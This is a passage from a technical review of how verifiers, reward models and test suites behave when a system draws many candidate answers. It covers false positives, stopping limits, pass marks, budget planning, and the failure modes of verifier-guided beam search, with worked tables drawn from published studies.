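| How the system uses 20 draws | Coverage | Selected accuracy |
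|---|---|---|
| All from model A | 33% | 29% |
| Ten from each, then a random accepted program | 51% | 18% |
| Ten from A, then ten from B only if none of A's passed | 51% | 27% |

Adding model B raises coverage by 18 points but lowers accuracy by 11. The tests accept about ten programs from B for every one from A, and most of those from B are wrong. Trying A first avoids most of the loss in accuracy, because B's programs are then used only when none of A's pass the tests. On an easier problem that B solves most of the time, adding B would raise both coverage and accuracy.

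Reward models tend to score a larger model's answers higher, whether or not they are correct. Best-of-N on a pool of answers from larger and smaller models may therefore mostly choose the larger model's answers, including its mistakes. Separate thresholds for each model don't prevent this if the system then picks the answer with the highest raw score from the combined pool.

### Verifier hacking in image search

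A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, and different noise gives a different image. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used verifiers to search for noise that gives good images. They compared a wide search with a narrow one and also measured image quality by other means.

Their simplest method, best-of-N, draws noise at random from the whole range of possibilities and keeps the highest-scoring image. A second method makes small changes to the best noise found so far. They ran both with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on 200 prompts. The search maximized either Aesthetic Score, which predicts how people would rate an image's appearance, or CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which played no part in the search, graded the results out of 100.

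| Search method | Score maximized | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Random noise | Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| Small changes | Aesthetic Score | 6.33 | 0.69 | 85.9 |
| Random noise | CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| Small changes | CLIPScore | 5.72 | 0.81 | 85.5 |

Maximizing Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. Aesthetic Score favours stylized images that may ignore the prompt, while CLIPScore puts little weight on appearance. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and argue that an unrestricted search moves faster towards the verifier's biases. Maximizing Aesthetic Score also lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58 on another benchmark, which checks whether images follow their prompts.

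The harm was limited, however. Gemini's grade rose in all four searches and was slightly higher for random noise than for small changes. When maximizing CLIPScore, the narrow search slightly reduced the side effect on Aesthetic Score but did not produce better images by Gemini's standard. Gemini may have biases of its own.

A related experiment shows that a varied pool can still produce similar results. It used an image model that draws a requested type of object, such as a particular animal. Searching for images with higher classifier scores made the objects easier to recognize but the images more alike, because the classifier scored each image separately, without rewarding variety. Making small changes to existing noise, instead of drawing fresh noise, partly reduced this problem.

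### Whether variety itself fools verifiers

None of these experiments shows that making a language model's answers more varied raises the false-positive rate. Stroebl and colleagues provide the main evidence on false positives in resampling, but they did not test deliberate diversification, which they list as a limitation. The human checks in *Mining or Synthesis?* also examine the effect of drawing more answers rather than more varied ones.

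Wang and colleagues came closest to answering this question with language models, but their test was too lenient. For mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored the candidates, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten highest-scoring answers was correct, so a user who receives one answer could still get a wrong one. For code, the model wrote ten tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed at least one, so a wrong program could count as a success. Varied prompts improved the results under both rules, which is weak evidence that they would improve selected accuracy.

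In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the verifier on hard programming problems. They found that drawing more answers from Qwen3-8B helped mainly when the verifier was good at rejecting wrong ones. This suggests that a system with a weak verifier gains little from rare correct answers, however they are generated, but the team did not test the generator's diversity. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied temperature, prompts or plans and also reported false positives, though one may exist.

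It is therefore plausible that diversity makes verifiers easier to fool, but the evidence is indirect. The calculations show what would happen if overrated answers became more common. Iyengar's results show that changing the model can alter a verifier's false-positive rate by a factor of 20, but those models differed in ability as well as in the variety of their answers. The tenfold increase in the example is an assumption, and a higher temperature or a new prompt could have a much smaller effect or even the opposite effect.

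A designer can measure the effect of added variety by running a pilot once with ordinary sampling and once with each proposed change, using the same problems, verifier and number of candidates. LLM judges are a poor source of labels for this comparison, since *Mining or Synthesis?* reports that they underestimate how often a verifier is wrong. If variety helps only on problems where ordinary sampling finds nothing acceptable, the system can try ordinary sampling first and use the more varied prompts or models only on those problems.

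## Deciding how many samples to draw and when to stop

If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, the only downside of drawing more samples with a pass-or-fail verifier is the extra computing time. But a program with a hidden bug can do damage that admitting failure would not, and each extra sample on a hard problem is another chance for the verifier to pass such a program.

### Charging for wrong answers

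In their work on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct submission, deducted a fixed number of points for a wrong one, and gave zero for submitting nothing. They called the deduction the cost-benefit ratio and tried values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Each model wrote 200 programs per exercise. For every limit K up to 200, a simulated system went through the programs in random order and submitted the first one that passed the original tests, or submitted nothing if none of the first K passed. Stroebl and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 random orders and averaged the scores. They did not penalize computation, so the only reason to stop sampling was the risk of submitting a wrong program.

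At a ratio of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts at any ratio because most exercises were easy for it.

However, the best limit varied a lot between models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. It rose much more slowly with the Code Llama and Command families, so their best limit was much higher, especially at low ratios. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also have no evidence about which ratio applies to any real deployment, though they expect it to be well above 1 where a bug could become a security hole.

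If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, submitting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1, 80% when *c* is 4 and 89% when *c* is 8.

### Why two rejections can be enough

When draws are independent, a limit on attempts makes sense only because the designer doesn't know how hard the problem is, and each rejection is evidence that it is hard. If the designer knew the problem's success rate and the verifier's error rates on it, the best policy would be either to keep drawing until the verifier accepts an answer or not to draw at all, because an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct on the first draw and the hundredth.

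The earlier model of easy and hard problems from Stroebl and colleagues shows where that limit lies for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. On easy problems 87% of draws are correct, and on hard ones 13% are. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

The verifier rejects 9.75% of draws on easy problems (0.13 × 0.75) and 65.25% of draws on hard ones (0.87 × 0.75). Out of 1,000 problems, about 57 easy and 274 hard ones therefore remain after one rejection, so a remaining problem has an 83% chance of being hard. The last column below gives the average score from one more draw when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

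| Draw | Chance the problem is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Accepted answer is correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | 84% | +0.45 |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% | 58% | +0.07 |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% | 42% | −0.06 |
| Fourth | 99.5% | 13% | 22% | 38% | −0.08 |

The third draw has a negative expected value, so the system should stop after two. Over all problems, the average score is 0.449 with one draw, 0.472 with two and 0.432 with no limit, so drawing until something passes is worse than trying once. (The published formula for the total score miscalculates the chance of reaching each draw. This affects the totals but not the best stopping point.)

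The best limit on draws falls quickly as the ratio of wrong-answer penalty to correct-answer reward rises, from three draws at a ratio of 0.7 to two at 1 and one at 2. Above about 5.1, even the first draw loses points on average. Below about 0.6, there should be no limit, because an accepted answer is correct 37% of the time even on a hard problem. Stroebl and colleagues ran the calculation with each model's own figures and found that, at a ratio of 10, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all models.

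Knowing each problem's difficulty in advance would raise the score more than choosing the best limit on samples. A system that recognized and skipped the hard problems could draw unlimited samples on the easy ones and score 0.538.

A stricter check on late draws can also help. If the verifier accepted fewer than about 15% of wrong answers from the third draw onwards, continuing would be worthwhile at a ratio of 1. For example, a designer could run a slow, thorough set of tests only on programs that pass after the first two were rejected. Systems that retrain on the answers they accept also need stricter checks later on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that the false-positive rate such a system can tolerate shrinks as it runs out of easy discoveries.

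Real problems don't fall into two distinct groups. If difficulty varies more gradually, a rejection gives us less information about what remains, and the best limit may be higher. This might explain the slower rise for Code Llama, but nobody has tested it.

The designer can estimate the limit from a pilot by finding the draw after which accepted answers are correct less than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the time. But late acceptances are rare. In the model, only about seven problems in 100 have their first accepted answer on the third draw, too few to tell whether 42% or 50% of those answers are correct. Replaying the candidates in many random orders, as Stroebl and colleagues did, gets more out of the data but doesn't replace having more problems.

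### Matching the pass mark to the number of attempts

When a verifier gives a score, the designer can choose how strict to be, and the best choice depends on how many attempts the system can make. In Iyengar's example, the judge gave each patch a probability of being correct, and the system submitted only patches that scored at least 0.5. With single attempts, this filter lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, which means the judge accepted about 77% of the correct patches (25.1/32.5).

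Suppose the generator is right on 30% of draws, a lenient pass mark accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a strict pass mark accepts 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows how often the selected answer is correct. In the last column, the system submits a random candidate if none meets the strict mark.

| Attempts | No filter | Lenient mark | Strict mark | Strict mark with fallback |
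|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 36.9% | 31.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 40.1% | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 40.4% | 71.3% | 71.4% |

Without the fallback, the best choice is no filter for one attempt, the lenient mark for two and the strict mark for four or more. Iyengar's method for choosing a pass mark from pilot data followed the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. For each number of attempts, from 1 to 16 per issue, it chose either no filter or a pass mark of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. On issues outside the pilot, its choices averaged 0.3 percentage points below the best choice for each number of attempts. Always using a pass mark of 0.5 averaged 2.6 points below, and never using the judge averaged 3.6 points below.

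The method worked best when it let both the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates vary with an issue's difficulty. A version that used the same true-positive rate for every issue averaged 2.4 points below the best choice, partly because it chose the strictest mark for 16 attempts when a more lenient one was better.

With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than using any pass mark. Judging by the last column of the table, this seems to be partly because a system that always submits something doesn't lose the problems on which no patch meets the pass mark.

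That advantage depends on wrong answers carrying no penalty. In the example, a candidate that fails the strict mark is correct only 16% of the time, so submitting it as a fallback loses points on average if the cost-benefit ratio is above 0.19. A penalty can also reverse the advice for a single attempt. At a ratio of 1, one attempt scores −0.40 on average without a filter, −0.14 with the lenient mark and +0.11 with the strict one.

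### Planning a budget from a pilot

The same budget can pay for more attempts, a larger model, or several judge calls per answer. Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that makes these choices together.

The planner starts with a pilot that usually collects 32 labeled answers per problem on half of a benchmark's problems. From these it estimates how each model's success rate varies across problems, how much the models' failures overlap and how often the verifier errs. It then calculates the expected accuracy of every combination of models, number of answers and number of judge calls that fits the budget, and picks the combination with the highest. For example, if an answer and a judge call each count as one unit, a budget of 64 units allows 32 answers with one call each or six answers with nine calls each.

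Iyengar tested the planner on the other half of the problems. The table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, from the configuration that turned out best.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar's planner | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Equal mixture of models | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 19.8 | 3.7 |

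The strongest model's large shortfall on MATH comes mostly from small budgets. One answer from Llama-3-70B used about eight units of budget, so with only four units, using only the strongest model produced no answers, while the planner drew three answers from Llama-3-8B and reached 36%. A sensible engineer would not choose the larger model at that budget. On CodeContests, where the verifier was real, the difference between the planner and the strongest model was not statistically significant.

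The case for a pilot is stronger when deciding how many judge calls to use. When a judge call counted as much toward the budget as an answer, using one call per answer fell only 0.1 points short on MATH-500 but 2.6 points short on GPQA. Always using nine calls fell 1.7 points short on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. The best version of the planner came within 0.1 points on both, because the pilot showed that repeated calls helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500.

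The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. If two configurations would score 50% and 45% and the planner predicts 40% and 36%, both forecasts are at least nine points off, but it still picks the better configuration. On MATH, the largest forecast error among the configurations averaged 11.1 points, yet the planner lost only 0.5 points of accuracy. Iyengar proves that the loss cannot exceed the difference between the forecast errors for the chosen configuration and the best one. But his guarantee for unseen problems is too loose to be useful, because it allows a loss of 60 points with 70 problems in each half.

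The published planner maximizes accuracy without penalizing wrong submissions. A designer could add a penalty by subtracting *c* times the expected share of wrong submissions from each configuration's predicted accuracy. This would favour stricter pass marks and could make skipping the hardest problems the best choice.

### Saving draws and sharing them between problems

Iyengar used success and error rates measured for each CodeContests problem to simulate how much a pass-or-fail system saves by stopping at the first accepted answer. Stopping early saved 5% of a budget of 4 units per problem and 25% of a budget of 256, with almost no change in accuracy. The savings were small because no answer passed the public tests on most problems, so the system used the whole budget on them.

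Moving the saved draws to unsolved problems raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average, about as much as choosing the best fixed configuration in hindsight. The system could also switch models as rejections accumulated, but this added little beyond the smaller budgets.

When problems share a budget, a system may also have reason to abandon one because the next draw might be more useful on another, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. Bae shows that, if the system fixes the number of draws for each problem in advance, adding one to a problem that already has *k* raises the expected number of solved problems by *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single draw solves the problem. Suppose three problems have success rates of 50%, 10% and 0.1%, and each has ten draws. An eleventh adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of solving the first problem, 3.5 points for the second and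 0.1 for the third. The draw should go to the second, because the first is almost certainly solved already and another draw is very unlikely to solve the third.

Many published methods instead give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae found at least 13 that do so in a survey of 221 papers. He tested four such rules with an average of 16 attempts per problem and gave them the true success rates. The best rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, it achieved 74% of the possible improvement over an equal division. For Pythia-1.4B, which is right on 1.3% of draws, it achieved none of the possible 8.4-point improvement because it gave too many attempts to problems the model could not solve.

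Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives a rough guide to how much these rules can help. In Bae's tests, the best of them achieved at least half of the possible improvement when the product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No test had a product between 1.5 and 4.

With a verifier, the system can choose which problem to try next after each result. If no prior information distinguishes the problems, the best policy is to give each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. Each failure suggests that a problem is harder, so the next attempt should go to an unsolved problem with the fewest failures.

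Earlier results from a related model can improve the allocation of attempts across problems. Bae used Pythia-6.9B's success rates on the same MATH problems to guide attempts by Pythia-1.4B through Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each problem from its current estimate and attempts the problem with the highest draw. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved from about 14% to 27%.

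The improvement shrank as Bae added noise to the earlier results. It was 12.2 points when the results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true success rates, 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42. At 0.29, following the results was worse than taking turns. When Gemini and Claude judged difficulty from the problem text, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models, and the gain was at most 1.7 points. Their judgments matched what strong models find hard much better than what weak models find hard. Such guidance is therefore most useful for a benchmark or training set that a team runs repeatedly, and least useful for new questions from users.

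It also needs a verifier with a low false-positive rate. In simulations with Pythia-1.4B, Thompson sampling added 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 10.1 with a false-positive rate of 1%, 6.7 with 2% and 0.6 with 5%. Bae's calculations show that the tolerable rate is inversely proportional to the number of attempts per problem. In this example, keeping half of the possible improvement requires a rate below about 1.6% with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4% with 64.

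When success rates are known, the best order is still from the most solvable problem to the least, even with false positives. But false positives remove its advantage, because a hopeless problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts a wrong answer to it. Bae counts only solved problems, so leaving a hopeless problem unanswered doesn't improve his results. If wrong answers carry a penalty, giving up deliberately could still be valuable at false-positive rates where he measured almost no improvement.

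### Forecasting beyond the pilot

All of these plans require estimating what happens with more draws than have already been tried. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from small pools generally can't provide this estimate, while Iyengar reports forecasts that are usually within a few points. These findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

Dorner and colleagues show that two verifiers can give nearly identical best-of-N accuracy up to any chosen pool size, yet approach 0% and 100% respectively as the pool grows further. The same is true for rising pass marks. In the earlier example with half of all draws correct, suppose that one draw in 100,000 is overrated. Compared with a perfect verifier, this lowers accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points with ten candidates and 0.1 points with 100. With a million candidates, accuracy is almost zero.

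If higher-scoring answers are never less likely to be correct, accuracy cannot fall as the pool of candidates grows. Even then, early results can't show whether accuracy has nearly levelled off or will eventually reach 100%. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy with up to three candidates, but their results diverged with larger pools.

The table adds three more tests to the comparisons between Iyengar's forecasts and a power law given earlier. Errors are averages in percentage points.

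| How the system selects | Largest N | Iyengar's error | Power law's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass-or-fail verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Original tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Judge with a fixed pass mark, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Highest judge score, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

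The advantage in the first row is large partly because the simulated verifier behaves as Iyengar's formula assumes. He also used different versions of his method in different rows, choosing the one he considered best justified for each.

The proofs by Dorner and colleagues assume that the designer sees only how accuracy changes with the number of draws. In Iyengar's pilot, by contrast, every answer has a correctness label and a verdict or score, so the designer can detect a high false-positive rate before it has much effect on accuracy.

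The usefulness of earlier results also depends on what changes as the budget grows. Iyengar's pass-or-fail forecasts keep the verifier fixed and add draws, so the same error rates apply at every N. In the resampling that Dorner and colleagues study, the designer uses a larger budget by raising the pass mark. This moves the verifier to a stricter part of its ROC curve, where earlier results may not predict its performance. Best-of-N has the same problem because the winning scores rise as the pool grows.

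A labeled pilot doesn't solve that problem if the damaging scores are rare. If one answer in 100,000 is overrated, a pilot of 6,400 answers has only a 6% chance of including one. Iyengar's results for the highest judge score agree with the theory, since his forecast depended heavily on how he modelled the top of the score distribution. Replacing the observed pattern of extreme scores with a bell curve turned a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate. The power law did better in this test, but the test used at most 16 attempts, so a late collapse had little chance to appear.

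Even with a fixed pass mark, a pilot may reveal little about a single hard problem. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and the generator is right once in 1,000 draws. Accuracy on that problem levels off at 50% if the false-positive rate is also one in 1,000, and at 99% if it is one in 100,000. In either case, a pilot of 32 draws will most likely contain no accepted answer. Dorner and colleagues' proofs concern one problem at a time, so data from other problems can't supply the missing information. Iyengar instead forecasts the average over a benchmark, assuming that success rates and verifier errors follow a pattern he can estimate from all the pilot problems together.

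That assumption fails if the pilot doesn't resemble the system in use. Iyengar also forecast coverage for a pool of 175 software agents, treating each agent as one attempt. When a small pilot contained only the oldest agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated the pool's coverage, because the later agents were much stronger.

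## Using a verifier to guide step-by-step search

A process verifier scores unfinished solutions, so a system can drop a bad start early and use the computation on better ones. The usual method is beam search. The generator proposes several first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the few with the highest scores. The generator then proposes several next steps for each one kept, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. The number kept in each round is the beam width.

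The potential gain is large. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the generator gets each step right half the time and never recovers from a wrong one. A single independent sample has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct. With a perfect verifier, a beam search that considers eight continuations for each step and keeps one would succeed 96% of the time. Sampling eight independent solutions generates about as much text but has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct one.

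However, the verifier now has to be right in every round. If it picks a wrong step 10% of the time when a right one is available, the success rate over ten rounds falls from 96% to 34%. Independent sampling reaches 34% coverage with about 420 solutions, and its coverage keeps rising with more samples.

### How one overrated step displaces every correct path

Suppose a question asks for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The correct answer is £100. The search below keeps two partial solutions per round and samples two continuations of each.

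| Round | Proposed step | Leads to £100? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: The discount was 20% of £80, or £16 | No | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | B: £80 is 80% of the original price | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1 | C: Call the original price *x*, so 0.8*x* = 80 | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| 1 | D: Take another 20% off £80 | No | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | After A: Add the discount back, 80 + 16 | No | 0.90 | Yes |
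| 2 | After A: The coat cost £16 more before the sale | No | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | After B: So 1% of the original price is £1 | Yes | 0.80 | No |
| 2 | After B: Divide 80 by 0.8 | Yes | 0.75 | No |

Both survivors lead to £96. The verifier made one serious mistake, scoring step A well in the first round, and A took only one of the two places. But A's continuations follow correctly from its false premise, so they also scored well and took both places in the second round.

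Four independent solutions that began with these same steps could have included two correct ones. Best-of-N might still have chosen £96, but the correct solutions would have remained in the pool, where a vote or a better check could have selected one.

### Where independent sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on each benchmark's training problems, and trained two kinds of verifier. An outcome-based verifier learns from whether complete solutions reached the right answer, and estimates the chance that a partial solution will do so. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, and predicts whether each step is correct.

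The search sampled eight continuations of each partial solution it kept. Sample size is the number of complete solutions each method produced, which for search equals the beam width. The metric was coverage, averaged over three runs.

Search beat independent sampling at a sample size of one but lost at larger sizes. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model started more than 20 percentage points ahead but had fallen behind by 16 solutions. On MATH, search with the outcome-based verifier fell behind at four solutions. The table shows search's lead in coverage on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest. For the "unfamiliar" rows, Yu, Li and Wang left that level out of the training data.

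| MATH problems | Outcome-based, 1 solution | Outcome-based, 32 solutions | Process, 1 solution | Process, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
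| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search therefore did worst on hard problems, where independent sampling is least efficient and an alternative would be most useful. The process reward model's larger deficits may be partly due to poor training data, since some of its step labels were missing or wrong.

Comparing equal numbers of finished solutions also overstates search's advantage. When search generates eight continuations of each partial solution it keeps, each finished solution requires generating roughly as much text as eight independent ones. Part of search's early lead therefore comes from extra computation, although a system with eight independent solutions would still have to choose among them. With equal computation, independent sampling would probably overtake search sooner.

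Search coverage rose as the beam widened, but more slowly than coverage from independent sampling. Drawing more continuations while keeping eight paths didn't help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

### Why the searches failed

To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang examined those in which the outcome-based verifier kept eight of 64 candidates per round. They completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if some round had viable candidates but the verifier kept none of them, and to generation if some round had no viable candidates. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and benchmark.

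This definition counts a partial solution as viable even if only one of its 16 completions succeeds, or if it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Some selection failures may therefore have discarded only candidates that were unlikely to succeed. Selection failures were most common when few candidates were viable.

A selection failure can also come from overrating wrong paths, underrating correct ones, or both, though earlier sections treated these errors separately. Because the search keeps a fixed number of paths, either error can push out the correct ones. The 77% to 89% figure therefore doesn't measure false positives alone.

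Yu, Li and Wang tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. The first randomly sampled which partial solutions to keep, using the weights of soft best-of-N, where a higher temperature (1/λ) makes the scores matter less. The second completed each partial solution once, had the verifier score the result, and averaged that score with the partial solution's original score. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often a round with viable candidates kept at least one of them.

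| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Equal weight on both scores | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished-solution score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

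The verifier's scores estimate probabilities, so they should lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with the top score is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as one with the bottom score. So choosing almost at random was better at keeping a viable path than following the verifier's ranking. One possible reason is that the eight highest-scoring candidates often share a mistake, while eight random ones are more varied.

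That doesn't make random choice a good search method, because a search that ignores the scores loses the advantage that made guided search efficient in the ten-step example. Yu, Li and Wang measured these gains round by round but did not report whether either method raised the coverage of complete searches.

Later work tries to identify which verifier scores are less reliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same team trained a verifier to estimate the uncertainty of its scores and used a form of Thompson sampling to choose which paths to keep, so a path with an uncertain score still had a chance. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary verifier-guided search. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty by rescoring a path with random parts of the verifier's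 network switched off. They prove that the loss from ordinary search can grow in proportion to the length of the search, while an uncertainty-aware method can make it grow more slowly.

### Coverage among survivors and the submitted answer

Yu, Li and Wang found the reversal in coverage among the surviving paths. It applies directly to tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs. The difference may be much smaller when a user receives a single answer to an ordinary mathematics problem, because independent sampling loses much of its coverage when the system has to choose one answer.

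Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured selected accuracy on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model released with it. Best-of-8 answered 72.7% of problems correctly, and the better of two beam searches, with a width of four, answered 71.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. The eight independent solutions had 79.8% coverage, so choosing among them lost about seven percentage points. At this small scale, search did not improve accuracy, but it also did not reduce it as much as the coverage results might suggest.

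Cinquin and colleagues also found that the verifier's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data. Best-of-N can avoid the weak early scores by using only the final score, but beam search has to use them.

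Among the tree searches, Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank across the problem sets. It completes partial solutions and uses the scores of the finished ones to decide which branches to revisit. The worst method always extended the partial solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree and reached only 46%.

### Small errors over many steps

Step-by-step search can go far wrong even when every score is nearly right. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that picks each step at random, with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score. If the score is the exact chance that the generator will finish correctly from that point, the method produces only correct answers, in the same proportions as sampling complete answers from the generator and discarding the wrong ones.

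In one example, the generator writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates any partial string ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the method picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This shifts about 19% of the total probability from some correct strings to others when strings are 100 letters long, about 55% at 1,000 letters and 98% at 10,000. The strings are all still correct but less varied, and the example shows how a small, constant bias compounds over many steps.

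In a second example, the verifier's score reflects every step except the latest. The score therefore cannot be used to choose that step, and the method does no better than unguided sampling. One step later, the score does show whether the choice was good, but a search that only moves forward cannot go back and change it.

Their algorithm, VGB, can therefore go back. It treats partial solutions as points on a tree and moves between them at random. From any partial solution, it can add a step or delete the last one:

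- the weight on adding a particular step is the generator's probability of that step times the verifier's score for the result;
- the weight on deleting the last step is the verifier's score for the current partial solution.

If a partial solution scores 0.8 and its continuations average 0.2, the search moves backwards 80% of the time. If the two scores are equal, it is equally likely to move backwards or forwards. (The version analysed also stays put half the time, for mathematical reasons.) The search therefore tends to delete an overrated step once its continuations score poorly.

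In the coat example, however, the false first step and its continuations all score about 0.9, so nothing in particular would make VGB backtrack until a final check rejected £96. VGB's main guarantee requires an exact check of finished answers, and every intermediate score must be within a fixed factor of the true value. Under those conditions, the distribution of finished answers gets as close as desired to the correct one, however long the solution. Backtracking therefore corrects errors in intermediate scores, but if the final tests accept a wrong program, VGB will produce that program too.

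The many backward moves slow the search, and its computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, or the square in an improved version. That is still far less than independent sampling needs in the worst case, where computation can grow exponentially.

A weaker guarantee holds without an exact final check. The verifier can make large errors on some partial solutions, provided its errors are small on average along the paths to good answers. VGB then gives most good answers a probability not too far below the ideal, and the designer can run best-of-N on its outputs. Huang and colleagues' analysis of finished answers starts from a small average error on the generator's ordinary output. That assumption is not enough here, because the correct answers may lie on paths the generator rarely takes.

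Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail with exact scores. Each score is an average over completions, which is the wrong measure when a search needs only one excellent answer. Suppose one first step leads to full marks in 1 of 1,024 completions and to zero in the rest, while another always leads to 1/512 of full marks. The second step's average is twice as high, so beam search drops every path from the first unless the beam is wider than 512. Random sampling in proportion to the marks gets full marks at least a third of the time.

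The experiments are small and cover artificial string problems, balanced brackets, Python test cases and English sentences without the letter "e". On brackets, neither of two step-by-step baselines beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting. On the Python task, which used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 as generator, VGB's test cases had lengths closer to the correct distribution (an error of 70, against 92 without backtracking), while two other measures were about the same. VGB usually used more computation than the methods it was compared with. None of the experiments involved mathematical reasoning, so they don't show whether backtracking would undo the reversal on MATH.

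### Newer tests and stronger models

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for how wide a search should be. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that the verifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The best of *n* − 1 wrong candidates then gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). This bonus exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than

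1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search. But the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. If the number of correct candidates grows with the pool, the same noise model sets no limit, because a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct.

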